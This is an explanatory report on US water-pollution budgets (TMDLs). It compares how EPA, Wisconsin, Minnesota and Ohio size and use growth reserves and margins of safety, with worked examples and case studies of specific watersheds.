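EPA never finalised its 2012 draft memo and has no formal policy on revising TMDLs, according to the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *All things TMDL* (2024), a guide for people who write and review TMDLs. EPA's *TMDL Support Documents*, an official list of guidance last updated in January 2025, includes the 1991 guidance but not the 2012 draft.

EPA's draft memo would not have bound the states even if EPA had finalized it, because EPA described it as not being a regulation or creating legal obligations. Its distinction between approval and notice is therefore only advice, but Minnesota still refers its staff to the draft and follows a similar procedure for its own reserves.

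### Wisconsin's rule and a slide from Region 5

Wisconsin has a binding rule similar to EPA's footnote. Section NR 212.73(3)(f) of the Wisconsin Administrative Code makes the growth reserve available to "other sources not allocated", which can include a source that existed when the state wrote the budget. Because the code limits the reserve to point sources, a small treatment plant that the state overlooked could receive a share, but leaking septic systems or an overlooked cattle yard with no permit could not. Wisconsin has used reserves for overlooked point sources, and a later section examines those cases.

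An EPA training presentation by Werbach ruled out using the margin kept for errors to allow later growth. It was prepared for the agency's Region 5 office, which oversees Wisconsin and five other Great Lakes states. This is compatible with Wisconsin's rule, which lets a source that was missed earlier use room that the state kept for growth. Using that room usually limits only development, while using the error margin for growth would reduce safety.

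The slide has much less legal weight than the rule because it is a regional official's advice and cites no statute or regulation for the ban. It describes the New York reservoir case as the only real definition of the margin, but the judges in that case did not rule on growth. The ban is also too strict if read literally, because EPA's own phased approach lets a state release part of the margin when new monitoring data justify it.

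### Minnesota's separate procedures

Minnesota's guide makes the growth reserve optional and notes that a state must guess which future sources deserve a share. If a TMDL has no reserve, its writers don't have to explain why, though some EPA reviewers ask them to. Without a reserve, a new source needs a spare allocation or an offset, which means paying for a cut in pollution elsewhere.

When the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency published the guide in March 2024, the state had not used the reserve for new or expanding factories or towns. It had used it in a sediment budget for the Mississippi River south of Minneapolis and St Paul, where the reserve lets treatment plants switch to pond systems with different discharge limits. It had also used it for phosphorus from people who already live in the watershed but have no sewer connection. When a town extends its sewer to their homes, the pollution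 moves from septic systems to the treatment plant, and the plant needs a larger allocation.

The guide gives a method for estimating that second reserve. It starts with the number of people without sewers, assumes that 10% of them will eventually connect to a treatment plant, takes 0.88 kg of phosphorus per person per year, and assumes that treatment removes 80%. For 1,000 people without sewers, this gives:

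1,000 × 10% × 0.88 × 20% = 17.6 kg a year

The formula printed at the end of the method leaves out the 10% and would give 176 kg. Such a mistake could make a reserve ten times larger than the state intended, leaving less for existing dischargers.

This use of the reserve resembles a transfer between two sources. It is not growth in the ordinary sense or a correction of an error, because the state knows that these people exist. If the state also lowers the septic systems' allocation when the homes connect, the total allocated to the river need not rise.

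#### Growth that needs no reserve

Minnesota has another way to make room for some wastewater dischargers. For sediment and *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates faecal contamination, the state can sometimes increase a discharger's allocation and the loading capacity by the same amount, on the grounds that the wastewater adds flow to the river as well as pollution.

The example river can illustrate the arithmetic, although Minnesota does not apply this procedure to phosphorus. The river's limit is 0.1 milligrams per litre. A plant that discharges 10 million litres a day at that concentration adds 1 kg of pollutant a day, and its water raises the river's capacity by the same amount. The gap between load and capacity does not change, so the plant uses neither the growth reserve nor the margin. A plant with wastewater above the limit would still need a share of the reserve for the excess.

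#### Spare load and missed sources

Some Minnesota budgets used to list an "unallocated load", the spare capacity at river flows where existing pollution was already below the limit. Since 2019 the agency has advised against this because it does not want pollution to rise until the water only just meets its standard. The concern applies equally to a merged pool, since an amount with no fixed purpose can look like permission to pollute.

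When Minnesota draws on a growth reserve, it records the transfer in a memo that forms part of the permit's public notice and tracks it in a database, without formally revising the TMDL. The TMDL usually lists the circumstances in which a transfer may happen. When a treatment plant closes, the guide allows the state to give the plant's allocation to another discharger, to nonpoint sources or to the margin of safety.

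Minnesota has handled some omissions by revising the pollution budget. A 2013 total maximum daily load (TMDL) for lakes in the Osakis area left out one point-source allocation. The state later added it, and EPA approved the revision in 2023. At Donovan Lake, the state had left a developed area off its watershed map. The missing area added too little phosphorus to change the lake model, so the state kept the loading capacity and corrected the allocations in 2024. Formal revision is slow, but it requires officials to check whether an omission changes the rest of the calculation.

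### Climate change blurs the line again

A warmer climate can increase pollution from existing sources, even if estimates of present conditions are correct. Heavier rain washes more phosphorus off the same fields, and longer droughts leave less water to dilute it. Neither a reserve for new factories nor a margin for errors in today's estimates clearly covers these changes.

EPA's *Climate Change Considerations When Prioritizing, Developing and Implementing Total Maximum Daily Loads* (2024) describes several ways states can account for climate change in a pollution budget. A state can calculate the loading capacity for projected conditions, or calculate it for present conditions and address climate change in the margin of safety or in later revisions. It can also include alternative allocations that take effect when a trigger is met, such as a measured fall in river flow. The paper imposes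 no new requirements, but EPA asks states to explain their choices where climate change is relevant.

EPA still uses the allocations to cover present and future sources and the margin to cover lack of knowledge. It also advises that if human-caused climate change adds a pollutant such as heat, the state should count it as a source, not as part of the natural background. In EPA's model of the Columbia and lower Snake rivers, climate change and dams each warmed the water about ten times as much as point-source discharges did. Leaving such a large contribution to the margin would make little sense, because EPA already knows it exists.

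Two pollution budgets in Vermont treat future increases differently. For Lake Champlain, an EPA model projected that phosphorus loads would rise by about 30% on average by mid-century, other things being equal. EPA expected the real effect on the lake to be smaller, since higher flows would also increase its capacity. Vermont responded with measures to limit the extra run-off, such as stabilising soil and protecting stream banks. For Lake Memphremagog, Vermont added 5% to the margin for model errors and uncertainty about future flows and loads.

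The Memphremagog wording fits the purpose of a margin if the 5% covers uncertainty about the size of the increase and not the increase itself. Suppose the state expects heavier rain to add 4 kg a day from farms on the example river. If it relies on the 10 kg margin to absorb this, the load will be 94 kg once the rain has changed and growth has used its reserve, and the chance of failure will be about 16% instead of the planned 5%. To keep the planned protection, the state has to include the 4 kg in the farms' allocation from the start and cut 4 kg elsewhere. The margin is then still available if the increase turns out to be 8 kg.

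This approach needs a usable forecast, and many states lack one. Minnesota has found that climate models disagree about whether water quality in the state will improve or worsen, so it does not require such modelling in its TMDLs. River records also vary by region. Between 1940 and 2022, the lowest flows generally rose in the Northeast and Midwest and fell in parts of the Southeast and West. A state that cannot predict even the direction of change has no expected increase to allocate, so it should account for the possible change entirely in the margin of safety.

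## What surveys of approved pollutant budgets show

Federal law lets states choose the size of the margin and makes a growth reserve optional. Several groups have reviewed large numbers of approved budgets to see what states chose. They learned a good deal about the size of margins and how regulators set them, but very little about growth reserves.

### Margins chosen by convention

Nunoo, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Margin of Safety in TMDLs*, used natural language processing to extract the margins from the text of a sample of TMDLs approved between 2002 and 2016. The most common margin across the states and territories was 10% of the loading capacity. Of the margins stated as an amount, 84% were not based on any method of estimating uncertainty. Nunoo's thesis on the same review, *Utility of Watershed Models* (2020), added that few of those budgets included a reason for the value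 used.

The margins varied with the state, the EPA region, the type of water body, its designated use, the model and the availability of data. Lakes and waters protected for aquatic life generally had larger margins. Some of this could be sensible, since a regulator may know less about a lake or may want more confidence when protecting fish. Differences between states are harder to justify. Local custom seems a likelier explanation for them than the states' different waters and monitoring programmes, because so few reasons were written down.

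The 84% figure also leaves out budgets that rely on cautious assumptions, because those have no stated margin to record. In its 1991 guidance, EPA expected most budgets to rely on such assumptions.

The National Research Council's *Assessing the TMDL Approach to Water Quality Management* (2001) had already described the margin as "typically an arbitrarily selected numeric safety factor". If the margin is too small, the water may miss its standard, and if it is too large, dischargers pay for unnecessary controls. A regulator who has not estimated the error cannot tell which mistake is more likely. The council also expected better estimates to save money, because a smaller margin can make a budget much cheaper to carry out.

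The council blamed EPA for much of this. EPA's guidance often mentioned uncertainty analysis, but EPA had not recommended models suited to that analysis or adequately explained how to estimate the models' errors. EPA favoured models that simulate physical and chemical processes in detail, and the council knew of no thorough study of how errors build up in such models.

Researchers had measured large errors in models. Simple models that predict a lake's average phosphorus or nitrogen from measured loads were off by roughly 30% to 40%. In a more detailed model of algae in Lake Ontario, errors ranged from 8% for nitrate to 390% for ammonia, and half the errors fell between 44% and 91%.

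If the estimate of the example river's capacity had a standard deviation of 30 kg instead of 6 kg, the chance of failure would be 25% at a load of 80 kg, 37% at 90 kg and 50% at 100 kg. The 10 kg margin would lower the chance of failure by only 13 percentage points. A standard deviation of 30% is probably too high for a well-studied river, since a model fitted to one water body should be more accurate than a general model applied to many. But where data are scarce, the customary 10% margin may provide little protection.

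Practice seems to have changed little since 2001. Nunoo concluded that few TMDL developers were following the council's advice. The percentages combine fifteen years of approvals, so some improvement in the later years might not show. But in 2022, *Model Uncertainty Analysis and the Margin of Safety*, a chapter in an American Society of Civil Engineers manual, still described probabilistic methods as something practitioners "may find helpful in future TMDL development".

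The number of budgets is one likely reason for taking 10%, which is feasible everywhere. States wrote many of the budgets to meet deadlines in court settlements, and by 2018 EPA had received more than 71,000 TMDL documents. Dilks (2002), in *Improved Methods for Calculating the TMDL Margin of Safety*, accordingly required any better method to be feasible for widespread use.

A conventional margin is also harder to defend than a calculated one when an applicant asks for part of it. If officials cannot explain why the margin is 10%, they cannot easily explain how reducing it to 7% would affect the river. For Ferson Creek in Illinois, by contrast, Nunoo estimated that a margin of 0.04 milligrams per litre could leave a 10% chance of violating the standard if the model predicted too little pollution. The same calculation would show how much a smaller margin raises that chance.

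### Growth inside the margin

There is little direct evidence of budgets that combine the growth reserve with the margin of safety. The clearest is Crumpacker and Butkus's remark in *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety* that a stated margin can include reserve capacity. They may have seen this in the budgets they reviewed, but the remark comes just after a summary of published guidance, so they may have been describing what they thought regulators were allowed to do. Either way, the two practitioners treated combining them as an ordinary option and gave no figure for how often states do it.

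Crumpacker and Butkus were more concerned about margins that consist of cautious assumptions whose effect nobody has calculated. They quantified such margins in cases involving bacteria, toxic substances, excess nutrients and high stream temperatures, and recommended that TMDL writers do the same. This would make the size of a margin easier to see, but if a state had combined growth and uncertainty in one number, it would not separate them.

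The Texas State Soil and Water Conservation Board, which shares responsibility for the state's TMDLs with the Texas environmental commission, also described the margin as serving both purposes. On its web page *Total Maximum Daily Load Program*, as archived in 2009, the board wrote that a TMDL includes a margin of safety "which reflects uncertainty and future growth". The wording may only be careless shorthand, and a one-line public explanation is weak evidence of what the board's budgets contained. Still, a developer who learned the term from this page could reasonably expect a share of the margin.

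Other officials kept growth reserves separate from uncertainty margins. *Addressing Uncertainty in Watershed Management* (Davenport, Dressing and Meals, 2015), a presentation from EPA's Region 5 office and a consulting firm, gave future growth its own term in the TMDL equation and limited the margin to uncertainty in the analysis. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's template for TMDL reports has separate headings for the margin and reserve capacity under each pollutant. The National Research Council used an equation with no growth term but counted "near future" loads in the allocations. It wanted the margin to cover errors in the data, natural variation in background pollution and the reliability of the models.

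*Navigating the TMDL Process* (Freedman, Larson and colleagues, 2002), an earlier review for the Water Environment Research Foundation, also treated the two as different problems. It examined nearly 200 approved TMDLs and surveyed eight state programmes in four parts of the country. It chose ten subjects that needed better methods. One was calculating the margin, and another was estimating existing and future loads from nonpoint sources. The abstract does not say how many budgets kept room for growth separate from the margin.

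The customary 10% margin could make merging more dangerous than the earlier examples suggested. In those examples, the merged pool was 20 kg, the sum of the two separate amounts. But a state might set no growth reserve and expect its usual 10% margin to cover growth as well. It would then hold back only 10 kg on the example river. Existing sources would discharge 90 kg from the start, and a single 6 kg plant would raise the chance of failure from 5% to 25%. If a survey records only the size of the margin, this budget looks the same as one that keeps its 10% strictly for errors.

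### Few budgets provide for a second look

A state can release part of a margin based on new data only after someone monitors the water and reopens the budget. Two reviews found that many budgets don't provide for this.

Sigford, Goode and colleagues (2016), in *Decades of Delay*, reviewed the 374 approved TMDLs for nutrient pollution in the ten states along the Mississippi. They worked for the Mississippi River Collaborative, a coalition of environmental groups. They checked each budget for a set of features, but not for the margin of safety or a growth reserve.

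| Feature | Budgets checked | Budgets with the feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allocations to both point and nonpoint sources | 374 | 203 (54%) |
| Adequate assurance that nonpoint cuts would happen | 203 | 10 (5%) |
| A way to track nonpoint measures | 325 | 25 (8%) |
| A date or trigger for review | 374 | 38 (10%) |
| A plan for follow-up monitoring | 374 | 161 (43%) |

The coalition had sued EPA over nutrient pollution, and some of its figures call for caution. It took its test for adequate assurance from EPA's July 2000 rule, which never took effect, so the 5% figure reflects a stricter standard than the states had to meet. The share of budgets without monitoring is more than 90% in the executive summary but 57% in the detailed results. The finding that only 10% had a date or trigger for review depends less on the reviewers' judgement.

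*Clean Water Act* (2013), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 25 randomly chosen TMDLs that EPA had approved by the end of 2007. GAO asked three people who had helped write the National Research Council's 2001 report to review them, and two of the three read each one. The reviewers found a similar weakness in 15 of the 25, which had no features to help ensure revision if it became necessary. As GAO acknowledged, 25 TMDLs are too few to represent the country.

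River Network's description of phased TMDLs therefore seems optimistic for many of these budgets. If nobody revisits the estimates, a state has no grounds for releasing the margin and may not notice if the margin is too small.

GAO also surveyed the state officials responsible for a representative sample of 191 older TMDLs and received 177 replies. The officials reported that 83% of TMDLs had met their targets for point sources, but only 20% had met those for nonpoint sources.

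Missed targets can use up a margin even if the state keeps its two reserves separate. Suppose the example river's 50 kg allocation to nonpoint sources assumed that farms would cut their pollution from 60 kg, and the farms never did. The river carries 90 kg while the budget shows 80. The unused growth reserve covers the difference until the state permits 10 kg of growth, as planned, and the load reaches 100 kg. The chance of failure is now 50%, although the budget still shows a full 10 kg margin.

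In this case, the margin was lost without anyone requesting or approving its use. To prevent this, the state would have to check that the farms had made their cuts before issuing permits from the growth reserve. Only 8% of the budgets in the ten-state review had a way to track such cuts.

### What nobody has counted

Nobody appears to have published a count of merged pools. One obstacle is that states' TMDL reports rarely follow a defined format, as Quinn, Kumar and colleagues (2019) found in *Tool for Searching USEPA's TMDL Reports Repository*. They built a search tool from about 27,000 records of TMDLs developed between 1975 and 2017. The tool identifies the models in a report by counting particular terms, and it does not extract the size of the margin. They also warned that EPA's archive is incomplete, which could bias any count made from it.

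Counting terms would not show which budgets combine growth and uncertainty in a single margin, because budgets that keep the two separate also mention both. Somebody would have to interpret the passage that explains what the margin is for.

A missing growth line is also ambiguous. The state may have expected the margin to cover growth, which would make the margin a merged pool. It may instead have included growth in the allocations or left no room for it.

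Even a perfectly accurate survey of approved TMDLs would not show what states later did with the amounts they held back. A state can draw on its growth reserve without revising the TMDL, and an official could issue a permit that uses part of the margin. The survey would still record both amounts in full.

The surveys cannot show whether states commonly use safety margins for growth, or how often growth reserves go to sources that the original budget missed. Answering those questions would require matching a sample of budgets to the permits that followed, which no study seems to have done. The available evidence on how margins and reserves are used comes from individual watersheds where officials recorded what they granted and why.

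## How growth reserves have been spent in particular watersheds

The published documents for four recent pollution budgets, three in Wisconsin and one in Ohio, record no use of a growth reserve. They do show how regulators sized the reserves, who may use them, and what happened when Wisconsin found two mistakes in a draft.

The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources (DNR) wrote the budget for the Northeast Lakeshore, a farming area beside Lake Michigan, and has drafted one for the Fox Illinois River basin in the southeast of the state. It also worked with Milwaukee's sewerage district on a budget for the Milwaukee River basin. Ohio's budget covers the Maumee River, which flows into Lake Erie.

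| Phosphorus budget | Total | Growth reserve | Margin of safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northeast Lakeshore, Door and Kewaunee region (2023) | about 111,500 lb a year | about 4,950 lb | In cautious assumptions |
| Milwaukee River (2018) | Set by reach and month | A separate term in the equation | In cautious assumptions |
| Fox Illinois River (draft, 2026) | about 116,500 lb a year | about 4,930 lb | In modelling assumptions |
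| Maumee River (2023) | 914.4 tonnes each spring | 1.5 tonnes | 20.6 tonnes |

The two Wisconsin totals in pounds are sums of the figures DNR published for each stretch of river, or reach. The first total covers one of the Northeast Lakeshore's three regions. None of the four budgets sets aside a single amount to cover both growth and uncertainty.

### How Wisconsin sized the Northeast Lakeshore reserve

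EPA approved the Northeast Lakeshore budget in October 2023. The area covers 1,971 square miles, mostly farmland, and has 70 stream segments and 12 lakes with too much phosphorus, according to EPA's *Decision Document for the Northeast Lakeshore TMDLs* (2023).

DNR calculated the reserve separately for each reach, using a rule set out in Wisconsin DNR's *The Northeast Lakeshore TMDL* (2023):

growth reserve = 5% × (total budget − natural background − general permits)

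The pollution budget for the lower West Twin River is 1,354 lb a year, of which 230 lb is natural and 11 lb is for minor discharges covered by general permits, such as run-off from building sites and some cooling water. The growth reserve is 5% of the remaining 1,113 lb, or 56 lb. DNR gave no growth forecast to justify the 5%.

In the Door and Kewaunee region, the growth reserve is only 4.4% of the total budget, but it is about four-fifths as large as the combined allocations of all the plants with individual permits, based on the reach figures in Wisconsin DNR's *Northeast Lakeshore TMDL Allocation Tables*. Most of the load that people can control there comes from farms, so most of the reserve does too, but only point sources such as treatment plants and factories can use it.

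#### Who may draw on it

Wisconsin DNR set up the reserve for future discharges, changes in the loads of current dischargers, and "other sources not defined through TMDL development". In practice, it covers new or expanding treatment plants and factories, small dischargers that move from a general permit to an individual one, and large feedlots that install a manure treatment system with an outfall. These feedlots otherwise have an allocation of zero because their permits generally forbid discharges from the production area.

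DNR never measured the discharges under general permits, but assumed that they made up 1% of the controllable load in each subbasin. If monitoring shows that existing discharges exceed this, DNR may also use the reserve to cover the difference. The reserve is about five times as large as the 1% allowance, so together they could cover discharges nearly six times the estimate, provided nobody else had used the reserve.

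An applicant must give written notice and show a need, after considering conservation, recycling and better treatment. An expanding discharger must also show that the request results from higher production or community growth, so a plant that simply can't meet its existing limit doesn't qualify.

For a new discharger to a stream, DNR compares three amounts and grants the smallest:

- the reserve available in the subbasin
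- the load that the plant's water-quality limit would allow
- the standard load for that class of discharger, after the cut that the budget requires in that subbasin

DNR also wrote that a new plant may receive more, up to a cap, if available technology cannot meet the calculated limit. The cap depends on the plant's flow and the highest concentration found at similar facilities. This passage is hard to reconcile with granting the smallest of the three amounts, and an applicant facing high treatment costs would have good reason to cite it.

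An expanding plant can draw on the reserve only for flow beyond what its allocation already covers, less any reduction it can achieve through better operation or affordable treatment. DNR based municipal plants' allocations on their full design flow, which is typically more than they discharge now, so many towns can grow for some time before they need the reserve.

#### Where the reserve comes from

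DNR takes each draw on the growth reserves equally from the discharger's subbasin and all those upstream. A plant near the mouth of a river can therefore draw on many small reserves, while a plant on a headwater stream may have only one. DNR argued that this gives dischargers more choice of location and suits large dischargers, which tend to locate on large rivers. DNR may later move a draw from one subbasin to another, as long as each stays within its loading capacity.

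### A calculated margin with no line of its own

The Northeast Lakeshore's margin is more carefully reasoned than the customary 10%. Wisconsin's phosphorus standard for streams applies to the median concentration over the growing season, from May to October, whereas DNR's watershed model predicts yearly loads. DNR linked the two through the ratio between the average concentration, weighted by flow, and the seasonal median. In outline:

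loading capacity = standard × (flow-weighted average ÷ seasonal median) × yearly flow

Wisconsin DNR estimated the seasonal median with a second model, then used the upper 90% confidence limit instead of the most likely value. A higher median lowers the ratio of the average to the median, which lowers the capacity. For example, if the average is 0.15 milligrams per litre, the most likely median is 0.10 and the upper limit is 0.12, using the upper limit lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 1.25 and reduces the capacity by a sixth.

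DNR then divided up this reduced capacity, setting part of it aside as the growth reserve. The margin therefore remains even after growth has used the whole reserve, which is when the margin should be measured. To release some of the margin, DNR would have to recalculate the capacity with a less cautious median.

DNR wrote that this method gives 90% certainty of meeting the standard. That figure is probably too high, because the confidence limit covers errors in the estimated median but not errors in the watershed model's flows and loads. DNR also counted its treatment of streambank erosion as a source of caution. The watershed model does not simulate this erosion separately, so the farm and urban loads include it. DNR plans to encourage work on the streambanks in addition to the full load cuts from farm and urban land, but this adds protection only if both happen.

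#### Doubts that neither amount covers

Three environmental groups objected that Wisconsin DNR had left tile drains out of the watershed model. These are buried pipes that carry water and dissolved phosphorus from fields to ditches. DNR replied in its *Response to Comments on Draft TMDL Report* that the model simulates such drains poorly and that the agency lacked data on their location, depth and size. It added that the loading capacity doesn't depend on how much pollution enters the river now.

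The reply is sound on the capacity but doesn't settle how to divide it. DNR divided the controllable load in proportion to each source's estimated present load. If tile drains carry more phosphorus than the model assigns to farms, the farms need a bigger percentage cut than the budget shows. The growth reserve can't cover the difference because farms aren't allowed to use it, and the confidence limit on the seasonal median was not designed for this error.

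The same groups argued that a limit on total phosphorus might not control algae, which respond mainly to the dissolved form. DNR answered that the two are correlated, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.93 at three long-term monitoring sites in the area. At the Manitowoc River site, where the correlation is weakest, total phosphorus accounts for only about 57% of the variation in the dissolved form. The margin and the reserve are both amounts of total phosphorus, so neither directly accounts for the possibility that limiting total phosphorus might not control algae.

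### A reserve in streams that are already over their limit

A growth reserve can be used only if existing sources have made the cuts that create it. Wisconsin DNR set a total budget of 1,928 lb of phosphorus a year for King Creek, in the Door and Kewaunee region, including a growth reserve of 81 lb. It also calculated that existing sources must cut their phosphorus by 4,660 lb a year. DNR's figures imply that the creek carries about 6,500 lb a year, more than three times its budget.

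If Wisconsin DNR granted the 81 lb, the budget would still balance, but the creek would get slightly worse. Nearly all of the required cut must come from farms. DNR describes farm cuts beyond the state's existing performance standards as voluntary unless the state adopts stricter rules for the area. Surveys of older budgets suggest that such cuts often don't happen.

As one safeguard, DNR calculates a new discharger's water-quality limit from the current condition of the water upstream rather than the condition the budget is meant to achieve. This may make the discharge cleaner, but the published procedure does not require DNR to wait until farms have cut their pollution before granting any of the reserve.

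In some other reaches, existing pollution was low enough that DNR required no cuts and added the reserve to the present load. Krok Creek, for instance, has a reserve of 49 lb out of a total of 1,035 lb. Using that reserve would increase pollution in a stream that has room for it, which is much closer to the example river's situation.

### Two corrected allocations

The draft Northeast Lakeshore budget that was open for public comment in early 2023 contained a unit error. Wisconsin DNR had labelled two factories' allocations as pounds a year when the numbers were in kilograms. Correcting the error raised both allocations in pounds, but the agency listed the correction in a single entry and did not say where the extra pounds came from.

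| Factory | Approximate draft figure | Final allocation | Increase | Reserve in its reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bemis Manufacturing, Plant D | 63 lb | 140 lb | 76 lb | 40 lb |
| Cedar Valley Cheese | 9 lb | 20 lb | 11 lb | 5.2 lb |

The draft figures here are the final allocations converted back into kilograms. In both cases, the increase was about twice the reach's growth reserve, so the reserve could not have covered it.

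The reserve appears to have contributed nothing. In the final tables, the allocations and the reserve add up to the total for each reach, and both reserves are still the full 5%. The likely explanations are that DNR recalculated the reach and reduced the shares of other sources, mainly farms, or that the totals were right from the start and only the list of individual factories was wrong. In the second case, no source lost any of its share. Comparing the final tables with the drafts would show which explanation is correct.

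These were corrected errors, and neither factory was a new or uncounted source. DNR could fix them easily because EPA had not yet approved the budget. After approval, Bemis might have been able to use the reserve, because it is on the main Sheboygan River and could have drawn on several upstream reaches. Cedar Valley Cheese is on a small unnamed stream and may have had nothing else to draw on. But DNR's list of permitted uses doesn't mention clerical errors, so both factories might have needed a formal revision.

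#### A discrepancy in the approved tables

Wisconsin DNR's final tables contain a larger mismatch for the Kewaunee treatment plant. The table of individual plants lists it at 1,273 lb a year, but the row for the plant's reach includes only 1,095 lb. The 178 lb difference is more than the reach's whole growth reserve of 102 lb. Three other facilities have mismatches of about 4 lb or less.

The tables include no explanation for the differences. DNR checked whether any plant's allocation would require wastewater cleaner than the river's standard, and it may have raised some allocations afterwards. If so, the extra load could be harmless, because wastewater at the standard adds enough water to keep its own load within the standard. If the higher figure is a mistake and the plant's permit is based on it, the reach is over its budget before anyone uses the reserve.

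EPA accepted these tables as final, although every page still carried a "DRAFT" watermark.

### The Milwaukee River's flexible list of waters

The Milwaukee River budget, which EPA approved in March 2018, limits phosphorus, sediment and faecal bacteria in three rivers and the estuary where they meet. EPA's *2022 Milwaukee River TMDL Update Decision Document*, which includes the 2018 approval, lists the margin and the reserve as separate terms in the budget equation. It describes the reserve as capacity "set aside for future growth" under Wisconsin's rules and does not mention missed sources.

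The budget also allows for growth elsewhere. Planners used land-use projections for 2020 to estimate the sources, and based municipal treatment plants' allocations on design flow. Industrial plants received less room to grow because their allocations started from the highest average annual flow in a three-year period.

The margin for phosphorus and sediment comes mainly from the models' tendency to predict slightly too much pollution. DNR concluded that the models matched the data well enough that no further margin was needed. Overestimating present pollution makes the required percentage cuts larger, which adds protection where officials hold farms and towns to percentages, but not where a plant has a limit in pounds, because the river's capacity in pounds is calculated from the standard and the flow. The models also underestimate how much phosphorus plants take up and how much sediment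 settles permanently. This is a better margin because less of the pollution would remain in the water than the budget assumes.

DNR assumed that no bacteria die in the river. This assumption is cautious, but DNR did not quantify its effect, so it is unknown how much protection it adds.

#### Sources found before and after approval

DNR calculated the load from one easily missed source of phosphorus in advance. Milwaukee adds phosphate to its drinking water to keep lead from dissolving out of the pipes, and many factories use that water for cooling and then discharge it. DNR obtained the phosphorus concentration from the city, 0.515 milligrams per litre, and multiplied it by each factory's flow. In the Northeast Lakeshore, some cooling water instead falls under the general permits with their assumed 1%, and DNR relies on quarterly monitoring and the reserve to correct the estimate later. Calculating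 the load first takes more work but leaves more of the reserve for growth.

In February 2022 EPA approved the addition of 16 river segments to the budget's list of polluted waters. The addition did not change any allocation or loading capacity, or use any of the reserve, because DNR had already calculated allocations for waters that were not on the polluted list in 2018.

EPA let the state move load among point sources without a new budget as long as their total load did not rise, the same condition as in its 2012 draft memo. Drawing on the reserve raises that total, so it avoids a full revision of the budget only if EPA counts the reserve as already approved for point sources, as DNR does in the Northeast Lakeshore.

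### The Fox Illinois draft

Wisconsin DNR's project page, *Fox Illinois River Basin TMDL*, describes a budget still in development that will cover about 1,060 square miles between Waukesha, Lake Geneva and Kenosha. No one can have drawn on its reserve yet, but DNR has kept the 5% rule in the draft. The reserve in each reach is about 5% of the phosphorus budget above natural background, according to DNR's *Allocation Tables for Total Phosphorus* (2026).

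Wisconsin DNR's *Calculation of Load Allocations* (2026) uses a hypothetical reach to show how a reserve increases the cuts required of existing sources. The reach can take 110 lb but receives 10 lb from natural sources and 150 lb from human sources. Without a reserve, human sources would have to cut 50 lb. At the draft's 5% rate, the reserve is 5 lb, which raises the cut to 55 lb.

The same rule gives plants in the Fox Illinois basin much less room to grow than those in the Door and Kewaunee region. The two reserves are almost equal, at a little over 4,900 lb each, but plants with individual permits have about 19,000 lb of allocations in the Fox Illinois basin and only about 6,000 lb in the other region. The reserve would therefore let permitted discharges grow by about a quarter in the Fox Illinois basin, compared with about four-fifths in the Door and Kewaunee region. Demand for the reserve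 may well also be higher in the Fox Illinois basin, which has more and larger treatment plants.

The distribution within the basin also follows existing pollution. The Brookfield treatment plant has 5,762 lb of the 6,223 lb in its reach. The reserve there is 308 lb, enough for the plant to grow by about 5%, and the plant could also draw on reserves upstream. Another reach has a reserve of 143 lb but no individually permitted plant.

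The public may find the reserve hard to notice. In a webinar on the project, Wisconsin DNR (2025) presented the equation with a margin for modelling assumptions but no term for growth.

### Ohio's small reserve beside a visible margin

Ohio's Maumee budget is the only one of the four that states its margin as an amount, so it is the only one in which a discharger could point to the margin and ask for some of it. In EPA's *Attachment 1 Approval Maumee Watershed Nutrient TMDL* (2023), the figures for the spring season, March to July, are:

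| Part of the budget | Tonnes of phosphorus |
| --- | --- |
| Point sources | 107.8 |
| Run-off from land | 547.0 |
| Home sewage systems | 8.8 |
| Margin of safety | 20.6 |
| Growth reserve | 1.5 |

Other entries bring the total to 914.4 tonnes. EPA lists the margin as 3%, which is its share of the five amounts above, not of the full total.

The growth reserve is only 1.4% of the point sources' allocation, or 9.8 kg a day over the season, compared with 134.5 kg a day for the margin. A new plant that needed 12 kg a day would exhaust the reserve and still be 2.2 kg short. Taking the shortfall from the margin would reduce the margin by less than 2%, but ten such plants would take about 110 of its 134.5 kg. An official under pressure to approve the first plant might still see the small reduction as harmless.

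EPA's tables record no request of this kind. But such requests are more likely where a tiny growth reserve is paired with a large stated margin than in Wisconsin, where the reserve is larger in proportion to the state's plants and there is no visible margin.

The growth reserve would also cover inventory errors poorly. If Ohio had underestimated the load from home sewage systems by 17%, the missing 1.5 tonnes would use up the entire reserve. The same error would use less than a tenth of the margin.

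### Which draws are on record

The Northeast Lakeshore has the most detailed rules of the four, so it best shows what a state may do with a reserve.

| Kind of draw | Permitted in the Northeast Lakeshore? | Recorded in the four budgets' documents? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New source | Yes | No |
| Expansion | Yes, above the flow already allocated | No |
| Uncounted source | Yes, for point sources | No |
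| Corrected error | Not mentioned | No; DNR corrected two allocations before approval |
| Relief for a source that cannot meet its limit | Only as part of a new or expanded discharge | No |

Draws on the reserves may well have happened without appearing in these documents, because most were written before or at approval, when nobody could yet have used the reserve. The Milwaukee River budget has been in force for more than eight years, but a draw on its reserve would not change the budget document. Wisconsin DNR has promised to keep a record of assigned reserve in the Northeast Lakeshore and to notify EPA of each assignment in writing. That record and the permits would show how much of the reserve has gone to growth and how much to omissions.

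Until someone publishes such a comparison, these budgets show only that Wisconsin allows overlooked point sources to use growth reserves, not that any has done so. The clearest documented uses of reserves are still in Minnesota. Of those, the switches to pond systems come closest to relief, and the sewer connections are mostly transfers. Minnesota corrected its omissions by revising the budgets, without using a reserve.

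### Why agencies want a flexible reserve

Wisconsin keeps growth reserves mainly to avoid reopening approved budgets. The state's Department of Natural Resources (DNR) can assign reserve through an ordinary permit, with public notice and a chance to challenge the decision. Once the reserve is gone, DNR has to re-evaluate the budget to look for more capacity. It warns that this can be "a very lengthy process" and may find nothing. If a budget has no reserve, state code forbids any increase from a new or expanded discharge unless the state revises the budget or the discharger pays for an equal cut elsewhere.

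The argument for using the reserve is strong when the omission is small. If DNR had overlooked a cheese factory that discharges 20 lb a year, a full revision of the budget could take far more staff time than the error justified. The factory would continue to discharge during the revision, so the delay would not help the river. Taking the 20 lb from the reserve gives the factory an enforceable limit sooner and keeps the planned total unchanged.

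DNR also called reserves "sound public policy" based on past experience, but it gave no examples. Its case would be more persuasive if it listed the omissions that reserves had covered and the revisions they had prevented.

This flexibility leaves future applicants in the Northeast Lakeshore unable to tell how much of the 5% will be left for them, because DNR has not said how much it expects to need for underestimated general permits and other omissions.

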